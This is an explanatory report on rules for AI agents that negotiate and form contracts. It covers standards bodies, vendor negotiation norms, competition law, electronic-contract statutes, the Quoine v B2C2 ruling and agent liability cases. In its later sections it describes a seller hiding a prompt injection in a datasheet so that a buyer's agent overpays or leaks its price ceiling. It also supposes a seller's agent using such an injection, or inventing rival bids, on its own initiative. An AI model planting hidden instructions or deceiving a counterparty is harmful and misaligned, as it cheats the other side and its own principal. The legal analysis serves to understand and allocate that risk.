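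According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), participants favoured forming a working group by 154 to 51 in a non-binding show of hands, but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. While 137 were willing to write or review drafts, only 42 were willing to implement the result. One participant asked why the communities around MCP and A2A, which already track long conversations, would rebuild their protocols on a new IETF layer.

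At the same session, Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would record who owns an agent, so that courts could assign legal responsibility, and mentioned the American Bar Association's interest. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that login credentials expire and do not establish a lasting owner, and argued that auditing is worthwhile only if someone can identify who was responsible for an agent's actions. Being able to identify them could matter more than any improvement in message format to a sensor buyer whose dispute begins months after the order. In November the IETF held a separate session on auditing, which listed agentproto as related work.

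A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, has been discussing agent protocols since 2025. Anyone can join such a group, and its reports are not official W3C standards.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: to help industry develop standards, to support open-source protocols, and to advance research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the public could take part in March and April. NIST usually issues voluntary guidelines, so the initiative should not be read as regulation.

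Companies also keep starting their own groups. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, and Meta have announced a Personal Agent Protocol, through which businesses could recognise authorised agents. In December 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Notion formed Interoperable Context, which concerns moving an agent's data between platforms and does not cover bargaining (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft Form Consortium to Make AI Agents Interoperable*).

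### Norms for how agents negotiate

A conformance test can check that an offer includes a price and an expiry date, if the standard requires them, but it can't establish whether the claim "another customer wants these sensors" is true or whether three reminders in an hour amount to harassment. At the IETF session, Altanai Bisht objected that the proposed charter put the behavioural security of agents entirely out of scope. The exclusion is understandable, since network engineers have no special expertise in fair dealing, but it means that others will have to address the subject.

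In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about negotiation. According to a Swedish summary of the report, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), the company wanted to understand how lawyers push for their clients while still respecting a reasonable outcome. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. The details come from unnamed people close to the company, which declined to comment.

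They discussed how often an agent should check in with its user during the talks and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic had also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. AP2's mandates already record what an agent may spend. A signed document like this could also cover the agent's conduct, for example by forbidding it to invent rival bids.

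Applying lawyers' ethics rules to AI agents would settle some cases, though perhaps not the way a buyer would like. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. But according to the official commentary, negotiators by convention do not ordinarily treat statements about what a client would accept as statements of material fact. If agents followed the same convention, the sensor seller's agent could still claim it wouldn't go below $37 when its floor was $31, but it could not invent a competing order or a test result.

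The convention works tolerably well between lawyers because both sides know it. A language model that takes the claim of a $37 floor literally is at a disadvantage, so agents need either to learn the convention or to be held to a stricter norm.

Cooperative agents may do almost as well for their principals as ruthless ones. In Project Swap, Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to care also about whether everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus brought a gain six times as large. Some cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book so that everyone would get a book. The participants were colleagues swapping free books, and a 0.02 difference might matter more to a supplier with thin margins.

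Anthropic's researchers also compared agents with human brokers. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients and pass exams before trading for them. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The test of understanding may be more useful than certification because it addresses the failure that Project Swap found.

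### What competitors may agree on

Vendors can't freely agree on how their agents will bargain, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals about prices and other terms of trade. A shared message format is usually legally safe, since each company can still offer whatever it likes in that format. Under A2A's extension rules, participants acknowledge that they may be competitors, that nobody has to implement an extension, and that anyone may develop a competing one.

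A code of conduct is riskier, even with a good motive. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled illegal an ethics rule of the National Society of Professional Engineers that forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Court saw this as an argument that competition itself was harmful, and held that a concern for public safety did not excuse an agreement to avoid competition.

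By that reasoning, vendors could probably agree that their agents won't send hidden instructions or forge quotes, since this protects competition. They would take a serious risk by agreeing that agents should always split the difference, even if they thought this was fair, because such a rule would directly affect prices. A norm about how often to consult the user is probably safe. Any vendor can also adopt its own rules without consulting rivals, as Anthropic appears to be doing, but a vendor that forbids bluffing may lose customers to one that permits it.

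Sharing software can itself create a legal problem. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The law covers algorithms that two or more companies use and that draw on competitors' data. Two sensor suppliers that rented the same negotiating agent would need to know whether it learned from both companies' deals.

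### Industry, governments or marketplaces

Industry-led standards can develop quickly. A2A went from announcement to version 1.0 in 11 months, and the people who wrote it also had to make it work in products. But the companies that write these standards have their own interests, and the people harmed by a bad deal are mostly absent from the process. Eight technology companies can be trusted to want agents that exchange messages reliably, because they all gain from it, but it is less clear that they would adopt a norm that made their agents win less.

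A public mandate would bind every vendor at once, so none would lose business by being honest. It could also carry penalties, which no standards body can impose. But a legislature acting now would be choosing rules for a technology that changes every few months, with little evidence from real trade between companies. The abandoned American plan to require one kind of radio in every new car shows how badly this can go. The objection to legislating now is much stronger against a mandated message format than against a law about who pays for a fraud, because such a law doesn't require a particular technology.

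Unlike the other two rule-setters, marketplaces can see both sides' messages, hold deposits, and expel a cheat the same day. They can also fit their rules to the trade, since people expect more haggling over a used car than over hospital supplies. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when prices are higher, and it may run agents that compete with the ones it regulates. Marketplace rules also don't cover purchases made on the open internet, outside any marketplace.

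A business can also refuse to deal with outside agents. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Kern (2026) asked Zach Shefska, whose company sells AI tools for buying cars, about this. Shefska would not force every business to negotiate with every agent, and he accepts that dealers need to verify an agent's authority. But he thinks a dealer that gives a human shopper a written price should need a compelling reason to withhold it from that shopper's agent. He has a commercial interest in this, but the principle is reasonable, and a simple law could express it without regulating how anyone bargains.

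It would probably work best for industry to write the formats, marketplaces to set detailed rules of conduct, and governments to settle liability and a few basic duties, such as not impersonating another company. Much of the liability law already exists.

### When two programs make a contract

In the United States, the main law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is any program that a person uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. A federal law passed in 2000 similarly prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because software made it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the company that the contract would bind.

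Ordinary contract law still determines whether an exchange contains an offer and an acceptance, and what the terms are, so Section 14 does not make every exchange a contract. In the A2A purchase, for example, a court would have to decide which message completed the deal.

The Act's drafters regarded such a program as a tool and wrote in their commentary that the person who uses a tool is responsible for its results. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt. Even if it is called an "agent," a purchasing program isn't a legal person, so it can't have the duties and authority that a human employee can have as a legal agent when buying something.

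Section 10 offers some protection against errors if the companies agree on a check in advance. Suppose they agree that the seller will read every order back for confirmation. If the buyer's agent orders 5,000 sensors by mistake and the seller ships them without confirming, the buyer can escape the order, provided that confirmation would have exposed the mistake. Without such an agreement, this rule does not help a company whose own agent gets a number wrong.

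The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Countries can choose whether to enact a model law, and it binds nobody until they do. The Model Law's central rule determines to whom an automated system's action is attributed. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take that action. An unexpected result does not by itself change the attribution.

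The Model Law adds a limit that the American Act lacks. The other side may not rely on a system's action if the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew or should have known that it was unexpected. A buyer whose agent does something bizarre therefore still has to show that the seller had reason to notice.

### Quoine v B2C2

In February 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal issued the best-known judgment on a deal made between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform and also traded on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges and placed orders to keep the market supplied with offers. B2C2, a trading firm, used its own program to trade on the platform without human involvement.

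In April 2017 Quoine's staff changed some passwords but did not update its trading program. The program could no longer read prices elsewhere, so it stopped placing new orders, and offers on the platform ran out. Two other customers had borrowed money to trade, and Quoine's software calculated from the few remaining prices that their collateral was too small. It automatically began to buy ether for them at the best price available to repay what they owed.

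The best price was B2C2's. Its programmer had set the program to offer ether at a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin each if the market ever had too few orders to calculate a sensible price. That was roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth around 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, because the platform's terms made filled orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the sales were void for mistake, because the two customers would never have knowingly paid such a price and B2C2 must have known that.

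This required the court to decide what B2C2 knew, although no person there had been watching. Four of the five judges looked to the programmer's knowledge, because the program was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input, so the only knowledge behind its trades was what the programmer had put into it. The majority considered what he knew at any time from writing the program until the trades. They asked whether he had expected that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and had meant to exploit this. The evidence showed that he had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 in an unusual market, and had not foreseen Quoine's failure or set out to profit from it.

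The majority also found that the two customers had made no mistake about the terms of the contracts. They had wrongly assumed that the platform would always work properly, which is a different kind of error. Quoine was therefore in breach for cancelling the trades. (It did win on a separate claim, that it had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2.)

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it was wrong to focus on what a programmer had in mind beforehand when the program was meant to trade without people. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. Such a trader would have recognised an obvious error at once, so Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades.

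The majority's test is predictable, which matters to companies whose programs trade all day. But it suits deterministic software, and the trial judge had expressly left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. A language model's developer can't foresee every offer the model will make. It's also unclear whether the programmer is the model's developer, the software firm that built the agent, or the employee who typed its instructions. Mance's question would be easier to apply, since it depends on the deal and what a sensible person would make of it.

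### A sensor deal above the ceiling

Suppose the buyer's agent accepts $45 per sensor despite its $40 ceiling, for a total of $22,500. The buyer values the sensors at $20,000, so it loses $2,500, but it would probably still have to pay. Under the American Act the two agents can form a contract, and the buyer chose to use the agent. The seller didn't know about the ceiling, and $45 is not an absurd price for a sensor. The Model Law leads to the same result for the same reason. So does *Quoine*, because nobody on the seller's side built an offer that only a mistaken buyer would accept.

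A company would usually also be bound if its human purchasing manager exceeded a secret spending limit but appeared to have the authority to make the deal. The buyer keeps its limit secret so that the seller can't charge up to it, but this also means the buyer can't use its best legal defence, that the seller knew about the limit.

The case changes if the agents had been discussing $38 and $35 and a missing decimal point then produced a price of $450, because any reasonable seller would see that something was wrong. Under the Model Law, the seller could not rely on the acceptance. Mance's approach would also release the buyer. Uncomfortably, the *Quoine* majority might not release the buyer unless somebody at the seller knew about the error before the deal closed.

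The buyer can avoid most of this by agreeing in advance that no order binds it until its payment provider has approved the mandate. The provider would then refuse the order at $45, and the buyer would owe nothing. Without that term, a refused payment might leave the buyer worse off, because it could have a valid contract and no way for its agent to pay.

If the buyer is bound, it may want to recover the $2,500 from the firm that built its agent. Whether it can depends on the contract between them, and software contracts commonly limit or exclude claims for lost money. The buyer would have a stronger claim against a firm that promised in writing that its code would enforce the ceiling than against one that only sold access to a model.

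### A deal won by prompt injection

If the seller instead hides an instruction in its datasheet and the buyer's agent accepts $60, the law strongly favours the buyer. The seller wrote the text to cause the acceptance, so it knew that the buyer had not expected to agree, and the Model Law would not let it rely on the deal. The seller's conduct would also meet the test that the conduct of B2C2's programmer did not meet, because the seller deliberately created an offer for a mistaken party to accept. Under general American contract law, a party can often undo a contract if the other side's fault caused its mistake. A court might hesitate over whether a program can be mistaken, but it would be very unlikely to side with the seller on that ground.

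The buyer needs proof, however, and may have none if its software kept only a summary of the datasheet or if the seller has since replaced the file. The buyer should store the exact text its agent read, preferably with the seller's signature. It also has to notice the attack. If the injection only extracts the $40 ceiling, the buyer sees an ordinary purchase within budget, and even if it became suspicious, a lawsuit would cost more than it could recover.

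The answer is less certain if an outsider broke into the seller's website and planted the instruction without the seller's knowledge. The buyer would then have to argue that the price should have alerted the seller that something was wrong. An agent that had just offered $32 and then agreed to $60 would certainly look strange. If the agent had accepted $42 instead, the buyer would probably be bound and could claim only against the attacker, whom it may never find.

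The hardest case is one in which the seller's agent uses the injection without being told to. The Model Law would attribute the message to the seller, because it uses the agent. But no person at the seller knew that the buyer's acceptance was unexpected, and the *Quoine* majority would look for a person who did. A court could reasonably hold that a company that lets its agent bargain unsupervised should have known it might do this, particularly now that published experiments describe the behavior. Otherwise a seller could profit from its agent's deception by deliberately not monitoring it.

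### Laws and rulings since 2024

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected an early attempt by a company to avoid liability for its chatbot. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for a chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement fares, and the tribunal member understood this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The case concerned a wrong statement, not a negotiation, but a seller that had told its agent to bargain would be unlikely to fare better with the same argument.

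California has since put a similar idea into a statute. From January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including that the system did not cause the harm. The statute does not specify how the principal, the software firm and the model's developer should share a loss.

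Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in court over whether a shopping agent needs the marketplace's permission as well as the customer's. Amazon sued in November 2025 because Perplexity's browser agent was logging in to customers' accounts and shopping for them. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary order against Perplexity, finding that it probably needed both permissions. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. If the judge's view prevails, a signed mandate from the buyer will not be enough for an agent to buy from a seller who objects, and large marketplaces will have considerable power over which agents can trade.

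In the truck case, contract law does little for the person most likely to be hurt. A car driver who hits two trucks after their agents misjudged a gap has no contract with either maker. New European product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly treat software as a product. Under these rules, an injured driver can claim from the maker of a defective braking estimate without proving carelessness. The rules don't help the sensor buyer, because they compensate individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not companies for a bad price.
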